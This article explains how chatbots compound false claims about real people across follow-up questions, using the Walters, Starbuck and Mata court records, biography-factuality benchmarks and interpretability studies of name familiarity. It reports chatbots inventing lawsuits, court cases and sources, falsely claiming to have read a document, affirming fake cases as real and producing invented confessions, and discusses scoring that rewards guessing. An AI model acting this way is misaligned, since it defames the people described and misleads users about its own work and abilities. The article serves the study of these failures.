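# How chatbots compound false claims about real people across follow-up questions

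## What is compounding confabulation, and what would show that it happens?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text by predicting it. These models sometimes make false claims about real people that no source supports, in the same tone as their other statements. Researchers call such a claim a hallucination or a confabulation. In compounding confabulation, a chatbot makes a false claim about someone, the user asks for more, and the next replies add invented dates, documents or quotations that fit the claim. In 2023, for instance, ChatGPT fabricated a lawsuit against the American radio host Mark Walters and then, when asked, produced the supposed text of it.

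Anyone reading a transcript can see false details accumulate, but will find it much harder to tell whether the first false claim caused the later ones. A model with almost no information about a person may invent an answer to any question, even if it hasn't already made a false claim.

### How a chat model writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these steps. The text given to the model at each step is called its context, and it includes the operator's instructions, the user's messages, any documents that a search tool has fetched, and the model's own earlier replies.

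The model keeps nothing from one message to the next except what training left in its parameters. OpenAI tells developers that each request is "independent and stateless", and that they can continue a conversation by appending the model's last output to the next input. OpenAI's servers can also store the conversation, but the company still bills all the earlier text as input each time. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes how Claude's output likewise becomes part of the next input.

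A false claim in one reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next reply. The format labels the claim as part of the assistant's message, but nothing records whether it came from a document, from training or from a guess. As de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, language models "produce fluent text without metadata or verification of origins". The assistant label doesn't even guarantee that the model wrote the message. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and developers can write them by hand. Experimenters can therefore plant a false claim in a conversation as if the model had made it.

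Many current models also write out private reasoning before they answer. Anthropic says its newer Opus and Sonnet models keep that reasoning in the context for later turns by default, while its Haiku models drop it. A doubt about some detail that was written in the reasoning may or may not still be in the context when the user asks a follow-up question.

### Why "confabulation"

"Hallucination" is the more common word. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to it because, in psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the term used when some patients with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome fill a gap in memory with a plausible account and don't recognise that it is wrong. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that the word is gentler on people with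 mental illness and implies no malice.

Sui and colleagues also define confabulation as a tendency towards "self-consistent stories" when the details needed for one are missing, which is close to the behaviour at issue here. Their evidence for this tendency is modest. They used a classifier to score how story-like dialogue responses were, from 0 to 1, and responses labelled as hallucinated scored higher than the others in all three datasets. But people wrote the responses in one dataset, and in the one with ChatGPT's fabrications the gap was small, at 0.655 for hallucinated responses and 0.638 for the others.

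Researchers have not settled on a meaning for "confabulation", and two narrow definitions conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) limits the word to claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that named the right target for a drug on some attempts and the wrong one on others. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, limit the word to errors that no rewording or change of settings corrects. They would call the drug error a "semantic illusion", since the model can evidently produce the right answer. Neither definition suits biography well, because a reader who sees only one answer cannot tell which kind of error it contains. In the broad sense, a confabulation is any fluent, specific statement by a model that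 neither the facts nor any source supports.

### Repetition, elaboration and entrenchment

Nora Velling is an imaginary woman who sat on a town council without incident until 2014. A user asks a chatbot who she is. The chatbot gives her job correctly, then makes its first false claim, that she resigned in 2009 over misspent library funds.

The user asks for a one-line summary, and the reply includes the resignation. This is repetition, because the reply makes the same false claim and adds nothing to it. Next the user asks what the audit found. The reply gives a date for the audit report, a sum of money and a quotation from the mayor. This is elaboration, because each new detail can be true only if the resignation story is. Finally the user points out that the council's minutes list Velling as a member until 2014. The reply keeps the 2009 resignation and claims that the minutes must refer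 to an honorary seat.

That last reply may show entrenchment, which means that a false claim has become harder to correct because the model has already stated it. The transcript alone can't establish this, because it doesn't show how the same model would respond to the same minutes in a new conversation. If it would also have insisted on 2009 there, then the earlier replies did not entrench the claim. Some evidence suggests the opposite effect: *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) reports that when conversations continued after a wrong answer to a trivia or similar benchmark question, the model tended to revise or reverse its position from one turn to the next.

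Some recent benchmarks count the patterns separately. *MedBench v5* (2026), a test of clinical models, has separate ratios for false claims that reappear in later turns and false claims that the model reuses as premises in its diagnosis. A third ratio covers new inventions, like Velling's honorary seat, that a contradiction sets off. *HalluHard* (2026) measures only repetition, by counting false references from the first turn that reappear later. The distinction matters for a real person because each elaboration, unlike a repetition, adds another falsehood to correct.

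### Four explanations and how to separate them

The simplest explanation is that the model has little or no information about Velling, as with most private people, so it invents an answer to every question about her and would have made the later inventions anyway. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) shows how readily this happens without an earlier error. Asked what "PGGB" stands for, three well-known chatbots gave three different expansions, all confident and all wrong. According to the paper, next-word prediction creates a pressure towards such answers, and accuracy tests then reward a guess over an "I don't know".

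Alternatively, the earlier false text may itself cause the later false claims. Once the mayor's false resignation is in the context, the model is more likely to produce a quotation from the mayor about it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) call the general effect context pollution and give an example from programming. A user asked for code using one statistical method, then later for code using a different one. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which caused a bug. When its previous response was removed from the context, it wrote correct code.

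A commitment effect would give a claim extra influence because the model itself made it, beyond the influence it has from being in the text. If this effect exists, the sentence "Velling resigned in 2009" should influence the next reply more when it appears in an assistant message than when the user has pasted it in from elsewhere.

The user's wording may also contribute. "What did the audit find?" presupposes that there was an audit. De Boer and colleagues compare such false presuppositions to the leading questions that distort eyewitness memory. For example, people asked how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" into each other may falsely recall broken glass. *MM-Snowball* (2026) uses false presuppositions to test models in conversations about images. One question presupposes an object that is not in the picture, the next refers back to it with a pronoun, and the third asks for inferences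 from it. The questioner introduces the falsehood in that test, whereas in a conversation about a person the model usually introduces it, and the user, with no reason to doubt it, repeats it in the next question.

These explanations predict different results when someone edits the conversation and asks for the next reply again. The table gives the expected number of false details in that reply, compared with the reply in the unedited conversation.

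| Explanation | Delete the model's earlier reply, keep the user's messages | Ask in a new conversation, in words that assume nothing | Keep the false claim, but credit it to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin knowledge | About as many | About as many | About as many |
| Earlier false text | Fewer | Fewer | About as many |
| Commitment effect | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| False presupposition | About as many | Fewer | About as many |

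No single column is enough to identify the explanation. Deleting the reply is the most obvious test, but it cannot distinguish a commitment effect from the influence of the text itself. More than one explanation can also hold at once, and then it is useful to measure how much of the error each edit removes.

The tests are also messier than they appear in the table. If the experimenter deletes the reply about the resignation, "What did the audit find?" no longer refers to anything. Specifying which audit repairs the question but reintroduces the false claim. Planting a reply is also imperfect, because the planted reply lacks the private reasoning that would have been behind a real one.

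Earlier text in a conversation can change what a model invents without changing how much it invents. Suppose the model's errors come entirely from knowing little about the person. In a new conversation, it might make up a feud with a developer instead of a library scandal, and the number of false claims would be the same. The earlier text would still have determined which story the details supported. A fair test has to count the false claims and separately check how many of them depend on the first.

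Kim and colleagues offer a way to check for thin knowledge. They put each factual question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and settings, and looked for a correct answer under any of them. About ten paraphrases were enough for stable results. For Velling, a researcher would ask how her time on the council ended in ten new conversations, wording the question differently each time. If some wordings bring out 2014, the model had the fact, and thin knowledge alone cannot explain the 2009 story. Ten wrong answers prove less, because an eleventh wording might have worked. Experiments on snowballing use the same comparison. In snowballing, a model makes further false statements to fit an earlier one, though it rejects those statements when asked about them separately.

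Huang and colleagues have run the deletion test at scale, though for another purpose. They took logged conversations between people and chatbots, on subjects from mathematics to creative writing, and had four models answer with the full history, with the assistant's replies blanked out, or with no history at all. Blanking out the replies lowered the quality of answers only modestly, while removing the whole history lowered it a great deal. But another model judged the answers for overall quality and relevance, and the study did not count false claims. The tested models also had not written the logged replies in the main experiment, so that experiment could not have isolated a commitment effect. No controlled study appears to have done any of this with chains of questions about real people.

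### What a score for one answer leaves out

Most of what researchers know about model-written biographies comes from single answers, which they score by cutting them up. The best-known method comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for a biography of each of 183 people, from the famous to the very obscure. A model split each answer into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information apiece, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then marked every fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The score for an answer is

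supported facts ÷ all atomic facts in the answer,

and a system's score is the average over the answers it gives, leaving out refusals. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and its figure fell from 80% for the people with the most written about them to 16% for those with the least. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, reached 71.5%.

Those systems are now outdated, but the method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reused the 183 names with GPT-4o and a checker that also searches the web. They found 94.5% of facts supported in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. The wider search matters because a claim that Wikipedia doesn't support may still be true. When Min and colleagues looked further into 30 unsupported facts about little-known people, they found support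 elsewhere for three.

Every atomic fact counts the same, so the score doesn't show whether errors compound. Two ten-fact biographies of Velling with four errors each would both score 60%. One might have unrelated errors in the birthplace, degree, party and hobby, while the other might have the false 2009 resignation and three false details that depend on it.

The FActScore annotators recorded some dependence between errors. They used the "irrelevant" label partly for statements that expand on an unsupported one. In one biography, the model said a performer had appeared in a programme, which Wikipedia did not support, and the annotators marked the further statement that the programme is a TV show as irrelevant. About 10% of ChatGPT's facts got this label, nearly all for that reason. In the final score, these facts count the same as any other failure. They are weak evidence of elaboration,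 since splitting one false sentence into separate facts is enough to produce them.

Min and colleagues also found that facts late in a biography are less accurate than early ones, which might look like compounding within a single answer. They offered two possible reasons: later facts tend to be more obscure, and errors may propagate. They could not tell from their scores which reason was right. Zhao and colleagues were able to separate the two by making the first sentence of each biography less accurate and having GPT-4o continue from there. Support for the rest of the text barely changed, from 90.8% to 91.2%. However, asking for 400 words on one part of a life produced more errors than asking for 200 words on each of two parts, which suggests that the model was running out of reliable facts.

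For one model writing one answer, then, thin knowledge mattered more than the influence of earlier text. This may not hold for follow-up questions, because no user asked one about the altered sentence and the alteration was slight. In the example that Zhao and colleagues print, an actor's birth date moved by a year and a day, which gives a model far less to build on than a resignation over missing money.

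## What does it look like in recorded conversations?

Lawsuits have put a few of these conversations on the public record. The most detailed record comes from *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia in which both sides described the same ChatGPT log. In two other cases, *Starbuck v. Google* and *Mata v. Avianca*, a user asked a chatbot for its sources, asked whether its answer was real, or asked why it had been false. The Walters log contains little of this kind of questioning.

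### An invented lawsuit, reply by reply

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state. The model had no internet access and little information about events after 2021. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had seen its press release and had a copy of the complaint. His friend Mark Walters, a radio host, had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the fullest account of the conversation and cites the log by row number.

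Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation and sent a link to the complaint instead. One second later, ChatGPT correctly replied that it had no access to the internet and could not "read or retrieve any documents".

Riehl sent the link again, with no other text. ChatGPT apologised, said it had reviewed the document, and summarised a lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it did not name, of embezzlement. No such lawsuit existed. ChatGPT may have taken the outline from the text of the link, which a model can read even if it can't open the page. That text included the foundation's web domain, the year and month, and the word "Complaint".

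Riehl sent the link a third time and asked "can you read this". ChatGPT answered yes, repeated the embezzlement claim, and now named the defendant as Mark Walters. Because the lawsuit doesn't exist, naming a defendant elaborated on the earlier false claim. It was also the first false claim about Walters himself.

When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT wrote one in the style of a real court filing. In another elaboration, it gave Walters a post at the foundation that he had never held and dated the post to "at least 2012". It also correctly stated that he lives in Georgia. OpenAI's lawyers describe a second request for the paragraph, but they cite the same reply for both requests, so Riehl may have asked only once.

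The lawyers' account omits the next exchange, which *Amended Complaint* (Walters, 2023) describes. Riehl asked for the entire text of the lawsuit, and ChatGPT invented several pages with a case number, a section on jurisdiction, two legal claims and a loss of more than $5 million. The reply broke off partway through the list of remedies, and Riehl had to ask ChatGPT to complete it. The invented document named the right court and listed as plaintiff Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who was one of the people suing the attorney general. However, the case number belonged to an unrelated case.

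ChatGPT did not add false details at every turn. Riehl also asked for news reports about the lawsuit, which could easily have led it to invent articles. ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021 and that it had no information about news reports on "this specific case". It added nothing false about Walters in that reply, although it still treated the case as real.

Riehl searched online, found nothing, and phoned Gottlieb, who told him the story was "completely made up". Riehl then asked ChatGPT to explain why its reply had nothing to do with the document he had sent. ChatGPT answered that the document "appears to be a genuine legal complaint" by Gottlieb against Walters.

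This looks like entrenchment, but ChatGPT may simply have been describing a complaint it had written itself. Riehl's document had never reached the model, so if Walters gives the events in the right order, ChatGPT's own version was the only complaint in the context. Nobody put the same objection to ChatGPT in a new conversation, and one log can't replace the controlled experiments on challenged answers. OpenAI's lawyers quote two more of Riehl's objections but not the replies, so their account doesn't show whether ChatGPT eventually backed down. Walters alleges that ChatGPT insisted it was accurate.

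Walters and OpenAI had opposite reasons to slant their accounts, so it is useful that both give the same false summary naming Walters and the same invented paragraph. The accounts differ mainly in what they omit. Walters starts with the reply that named him and leaves out ChatGPT's warning that it could not open links, while OpenAI's lawyers leave the invented complaint out of their statement of facts. Walters also gives the date as 4 May, and OpenAI gives it as 3 May. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes the court's order in *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). Those quotations match OpenAI's sequence: an accurate summary of the pasted text, a refusal to open the link, two more attempts, and then the false claim.

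Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, on three grounds that Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarises. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were, as a public figure must prove. Third, he admitted that the output had not harmed him. Cason counted ChatGPT's statements about the link and its knowledge cutoff among the warnings to Riehl, so the contradictions in the conversation helped OpenAI. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case so weak that it reveals little about how other courts will treat such claims.

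### The same prompts a day later

According to OpenAI, Riehl and Walters each re-entered Riehl's prompts word for word on 4 May. Neither got the false story, and Walters testified that he knew of no other time ChatGPT had produced it.

This suggests that the story about Walters was not a fixed falsehood stored in the model. The story fits the narrower definition of confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. But two attempts are weak evidence, because if the prompts led to the story one time in ten, both attempts would miss it 81% of the time. OpenAI's lawyers also report only that the mistake did not recur. ChatGPT may have declined to summarise the link both times, or it may have invented a lawsuit against somebody else.

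In the original conversation, once ChatGPT had named Walters, it kept using the name in the paragraph, the full complaint and the reply to Riehl's objection. The name did not come up in new conversations. The most likely reason is that it was still in the context of the original one, and in that sense the earlier text probably did shape the later inventions.

It may not have made them more numerous, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo had no access to the complaint, so it might have invented just as much about a different defendant. In Riehl's first conversation, the same chatbot was given the real text and summarised the lawsuit correctly, which supports the view that the trouble began because it lacked the complaint.

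### When the user asks for sources

Users who doubt a claim often ask for its source. Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, did this in December 2023 after learning that Google's chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. Starbuck (2025), in *Complaint*, alleges that Bard listed newspaper articles, videos, social-media posts and two books, all of them fabricated. Some of the links were dead, and others led to real websites that did not contain the material. These sources are elaboration too, but they add supposed evidence for the false claim rather than new events in Starbuck's life.

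The 22 statements that Starbuck is suing over date from August to October 2025. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini by that time and also offered a related chatbot called Gemma, although Claims Journal (2026) described the lawsuit as a case about Bard. The statements include false accusations of sexual misconduct and other crimes. Starbuck's account is an allegation, but Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

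In Starbuck's account, a nonexistent magazine article comes up on several days in August and again in October, with different contents each time. When a user asked Gemma to elaborate on it, Gemma supplied further accusations that the article supposedly contained. The names of the fictional accusers changed from one query to another.

The recurring article is harder to explain than the Walters story, which vanished overnight. The models may have had a stable tendency to invent that article, or users who had seen it in one reply may have put it back into the context by naming it in their next question. Starbuck gives few of the prompts, so either is possible. He also alleges that Google's chatbots credited false stories to named journalists, which would mean the invented evidence made false claims about those journalists too.

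The same thing happened to several judges in *Mata v. Avianca*. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, represented a client suing the airline Avianca over an injured knee, and Avianca argued that the client had sued too late. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) lists Schwartz's prompts. The first told ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit on such claims, and ChatGPT did so without citing any cases. Schwartz then typed "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT invented court decisions in response. In this case the user had supplied the conclusion, and he worded every follow-up request as if support for it existed.

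One fake decision, "Varghese", cited four other decisions that do not exist and gave wrong citations for two more. Another cited itself as a precedent. "Varghese" is also inconsistent, beginning as a claim over one man's death and turning into a different man's complaint that the airline refused to let him board. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The shifting story is a poor match for the definition of confabulation as a tendency towards "self-consistent stories". ChatGPT produced the right type of material at each point, with plausible case names and real judges, but did not keep the facts consistent between passages.

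Schwartz's side filed the fake cases in court. Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to every judge named as an author of the fake decisions.

### When the user asks whether it is true

Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT said they were real too. Each reply repeated the false claim that the cases were real and added places to find them.

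The screenshots of this exchange are undated, and Schwartz gave two accounts of it. In May 2023 he said he had relied on the replies as assurances. In June he swore that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. Castel treated the conflict between the accounts as evidence of bad faith.

The date matters less for judging the chatbot than whether the fake cases were still in its context. Schwartz's wording, "the other cases you provided", suggests that they were. But the exchange doesn't establish entrenchment, because the chatbot might have said yes to a first-time question about "Varghese" even if it hadn't invented the case.

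The court records also show that two users thought of reasons why a missing source might still exist. Schwartz testified that when he couldn't find a case he thought, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere", and supposed that it might be unpublished. Even Riehl, who knew far more about his subject, testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in files closed to the public. ChatGPT had not offered either explanation, and a user who believes such an explanation has a reason to keep asking.

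Starbuck alleges that when a user pressed Gemma in August 2025 on one of the accusations against him, it replied, "I fabricated that information", but then claimed that the women in question had accused him of something else. The women were also invented, so Gemma had replaced one false claim with another involving the same fictional people.

Gemma made the original kind of accusation again on the same day, citing new fake articles. Starbuck presents this as the chatbot going back on its admission, but he lists the outputs by date, not by conversation. If this output came from a new conversation, the admission was not in the context and could not have affected it.

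### When the user asks why

According to Starbuck, on 9 September 2025 Gemini attributed its false claims about him to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. It also stated that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him, and that it had tried to alert Google without success. Later it described the executives' motives.

This confession may be as much a confabulation as the accusations were. A chatbot answers "Why did you do that?" as it answers any other question, by predicting text that follows from the conversation so far, not by consulting a record of its reasons. To report accurately how many users had received false claims, Gemini would have needed access to Google's usage data, and to report what the executives wanted, it would have needed a source inside the company. Starbuck describes neither. Training could have left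 a real bias in the model, but that bias would not include a record of who put it there or why. Gemini did have a conversation about its own false statements, and a confession is a natural continuation of one.

Starbuck's own account gives a reason to doubt such confessions. In December 2023 he asked Bard whether it had ever lied about him. Bard replied that it had been doing so since October, and that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised to him. Starbuck says Google did neither. The later confession is also about Google's conduct, so it may be false too.

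ChatGPT also made unreliable claims about itself in the Walters log. It first said, correctly, that it could not open links. It then said that it had reviewed the linked document, and then that it could read the document.

Some admissions are still accurate. According to Starbuck, Gemma was right when it said "I fabricated that information," and anyone could check this by looking for the supposed accusers. People outside Google, at least, have no comparable way to check a claim about motive.

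Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, had not shown that anyone responsible at Google knew they were false, and had not properly claimed damages. It also pointed to the warnings it gives users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the AI's confession while claiming that the AI routinely misrepresented the truth about him. It also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the confession. Starbuck writes that Gemini made the admission "in response to a user prompt", but he does not quote the prompt.

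In July 2026, the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) denied Google's motion in full. At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks whether the claim could possibly succeed, not whether it probably will. Under that standard, Adams declined to treat the figure of 2,843,917 users as "so totally incredible as to be disregarded". The judge called the theory of engineered bias "sensational" but left it for the parties to investigate in discovery, where each side can demand evidence from the other.

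Adams did not find that the confession was true, but relied on its number of users to infer that people other than Starbuck had received the false claims, which a defamation case requires. Google's records could show whether the number has any basis, which asking Gemini again could not do.

### What is missing from the logs

These court cases don't show how often a false claim grows, because nobody sues over a conversation in which the chatbot declined to answer. Starbuck lists 22 statements from about nine weeks but doesn't say how many questions it took to get them. He also says that other companies' chatbots did not make the same claims about him when he tried them. The users were also unusual, since Riehl kept asking when he already knew the answers were wrong, and Starbuck was asking chatbots about himself.

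The 2023 conversations also involved models that companies have since replaced. A chatbot able to open Riehl's link could have summarised the real lawsuit. Starbuck's allegations, if accurate, show that Google's products were still producing fake sources in late 2025, but they come from one man's experience with one company.

The logs also lack any comparison that could identify a cause. When ChatGPT wrote the paragraph about Walters, it had no information about the lawsuit, the embezzlement story was already in the context, and Riehl's request assumed that the paragraph existed. Separating these influences would require editing the conversation at that point and asking again. The attempts on 4 May started from the beginning, so they tested only whether the false story would arise again.

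## Why does a model invent details about a person in the first place?

ChatGPT told Riehl it couldn't open links, then made up a lawsuit for him in its next reply, though it had no more information than before. Missing facts therefore only partly explain the invention. The chatbot also answered when it could have declined.

### Facts too rare to learn

Nora Velling's date of birth can't be worked out from her name, so a model can reliably give the right date only if its training text contained it. For most private people, the text contains it once or not at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays to explain errors in base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. It shows that a good base model will generate some false statements even if its training text contains none.

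Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and use the base model to sort them. A statement passes if the model gives it more than a certain probability, set at 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

share of written statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of test statements sorted wrongly − (possible true statements ÷ possible false statements) − δ

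The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text overall, and it is normally small after this stage of training.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally prominent people, and the model has learned the birthdays of 800 but not the other 200. For those 200, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. This puts every date, including the right one, just below the threshold, so the model rejects 200 of the 1,000 true birthdays. True statements make up half the test, so it sorts 10% of the test wrongly, and doubling that gives 20%. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the next term subtracts 1/364, or about 0.3%. Since δ is zero in this example, at least 19.7% of the birthdays the model writes must be false. A direct count gives 19.9%, because the model writes about an unknown person 20% of the time and gets the date wrong 364 times in 365.

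Nobody has a list of the birthdays missing from a model's training text, but the number that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how many are missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well memorise some of those single mentions, but a text with many of them has probably left out many other people altogether. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen.

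This floor doesn't apply to every possible model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would make no errors if it always wrote "I don't know", though it would predict text very poorly. A chatbot has had further training and could have learned to decline to answer.

### Tests that reward a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the year Velling left the council, a guess is worth 0.1 points on average and declining is worth none. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would be worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and the model would do better to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for the usual scoring produce models that bluff, like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. They doubt that a few extra hallucination tests will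 change this while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

Kalai and his colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each made up a different title and gave a wrong year.

OpenAI's April 2025 results on PersonQA, its test of questions about public figures, fit the argument. According to the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the older o1 model answered 47% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%. The newer o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, so a leaderboard that counted only correct answers would have ranked it above o1. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall, true and false. The smaller o4-mini did worse on both measures, with 36%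 correct and 48% hallucinated. These figures don't show that benchmark scoring caused the difference, and all three models are now old.

### How a model tells a familiar name from an unfamiliar one

A model can decline at the right moments only if it has some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar, and models seem to have one. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token, to predict whether a person had appeared in the training text. The classifier scored above 90% for models with more than 2 billion parameters.

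In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), the best-known attempt to find this signal, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an item "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, to look for those that were active almost exclusively on one group. One feature responded to known names of all four types, and another to unknown ones. The "unknown" feature also responded to misspellings such as "Michael Joordan".

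They then steered the chat version of the model by strengthening one feature at a time while it answered 100 questions about unknown items. With the "unknown" feature turned up, the smaller model declined almost every question, and it also declined one about a famous basketball player. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The evidence that this feature causes invention is mainly one example, in which the model declined to answer a question about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown but made up an answer once steered. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) later reported that steering could suppress refusals as easily as induce them.

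Anthropic found a similar arrangement in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues describe a group of "can't answer" features that stay active unless a familiar name switches them off. The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin, a made-up person, plays, and it declined to answer. When they interfered with these features, it answered chess.

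Steering of this kind can mislead because it may push a feature far beyond its normal range. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the Gemma experiment and got the same strong effect, with refusals on unknown items rising from 33% to 79%. When they set the "unknown" feature to a high value within its normal range, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Pushing the feature beyond that range at the same place in the model raised refusals by 12 points.

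That result casts more doubt on the particular feature than on the existence of a familiarity signal. In another test, Che and Li asked the same question about an item using either its common name or a rare alias, and accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the model's whole internal state at the common name into the alias version recovered nearly all of that gain, while copying only the "known" feature recovered none of it. They also tested a broader signal, the average difference between the model's activations on known and unknown items. In Llama 3.1 8B, inserting this signal reproduced 89% of the normal difference in refusals, but removing it eliminated only 7%, so the model may have other ways of reaching the same decision.

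A model can also contain a clear signal that a name is fake and still answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in one model's activations that perfectly separated invented entities, such as the country "Norlandia", from real ones. The model was, if anything, less likely to refuse along that direction. Its output depended mostly on a much larger signal that copied part of the invented name.

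The hardest cases may be people whose names a model recognises but whose lives it knows little about. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a family of Polish models on famous, obscure and invented athletes. A measure taken from the models' activations separated famous from obscure real athletes almost perfectly, scoring 0.971 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance. Yet on the strictest scoring, the smallest model gave correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes, and a model seven times larger did so for 19. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, named a famous one that he hadn't written. They suggest that the model recognised his name, which switched off the refusal, but couldn't recall what he had published.

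### Who is unfamiliar

These models fail to recognise far more people than you would expect from those people's achievements. In July 2026, Li and Shi published NameRank, a recognition score for 4,685 people, products, papers and other entities, in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They asked 36 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, to describe each one from memory. They gave the model the name and a short description, such as the person's job and field, and told it to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the name.

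Another model judged each reply, counting it as recognition only if it contained at least one specific, correct fact that wasn't in the prompt and that a model couldn't easily guess. An entity's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that passed, so a score of 0.12 means about four did.

| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
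| Researchers with 500 to 30,000 citations | 0.40 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Authors listed on the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
| Authors listed on the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Gold medallists at China's national mathematics olympiad | 0.03 |
| Invented people | 0.02 or less |

Li and Shi conclude that recognition goes to people who have attached their name to something others write about, such as a software tool or a named method. A medal or a place on a long author list adds little recognition. Even among researchers, citation counts explain only about a fifth of the variation in recognition. A town councillor would presumably score close to zero, although the study didn't include anyone that private.

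Many of the models replied "unknown" when they should have, but some wrote a confident biography for every name, even though they were told explicitly that they could decline. Li and Shi call these models "fluent hallucinators" but don't identify them. They report that the few false positives on invented people came mostly from smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

Of the 128,349 replies across the whole panel that weren't refusals, the judge found no creditable fact in 43,831, or 34%. That is an upper limit on the share that was entirely invented, because some of those replies may only have restated the prompt. The figure includes replies about software and papers, not only people, and it leaves out false details in replies that had one fact right. Readers would have trouble spotting the failures, because a made-up biography of a computer scientist still discusses the right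 branch of computer science. On an automatic measure of similarity to a correct reference text, failed replies averaged 0.80 and passing replies 0.88.

Whether a model invents details seems to depend a good deal on how the question is asked. Li and Shi also showed three leading models pairs of names and asked which one they knew more about, with "neither" as an option. In 684 comparisons between an invented name and one the model knew, a model chose the invented name once. The models could evidently tell the difference when asked about their own knowledge. A question like "What did the audit find?" doesn't prompt them to check whether they know anything about the person.

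### Can a name become familiar during the conversation?

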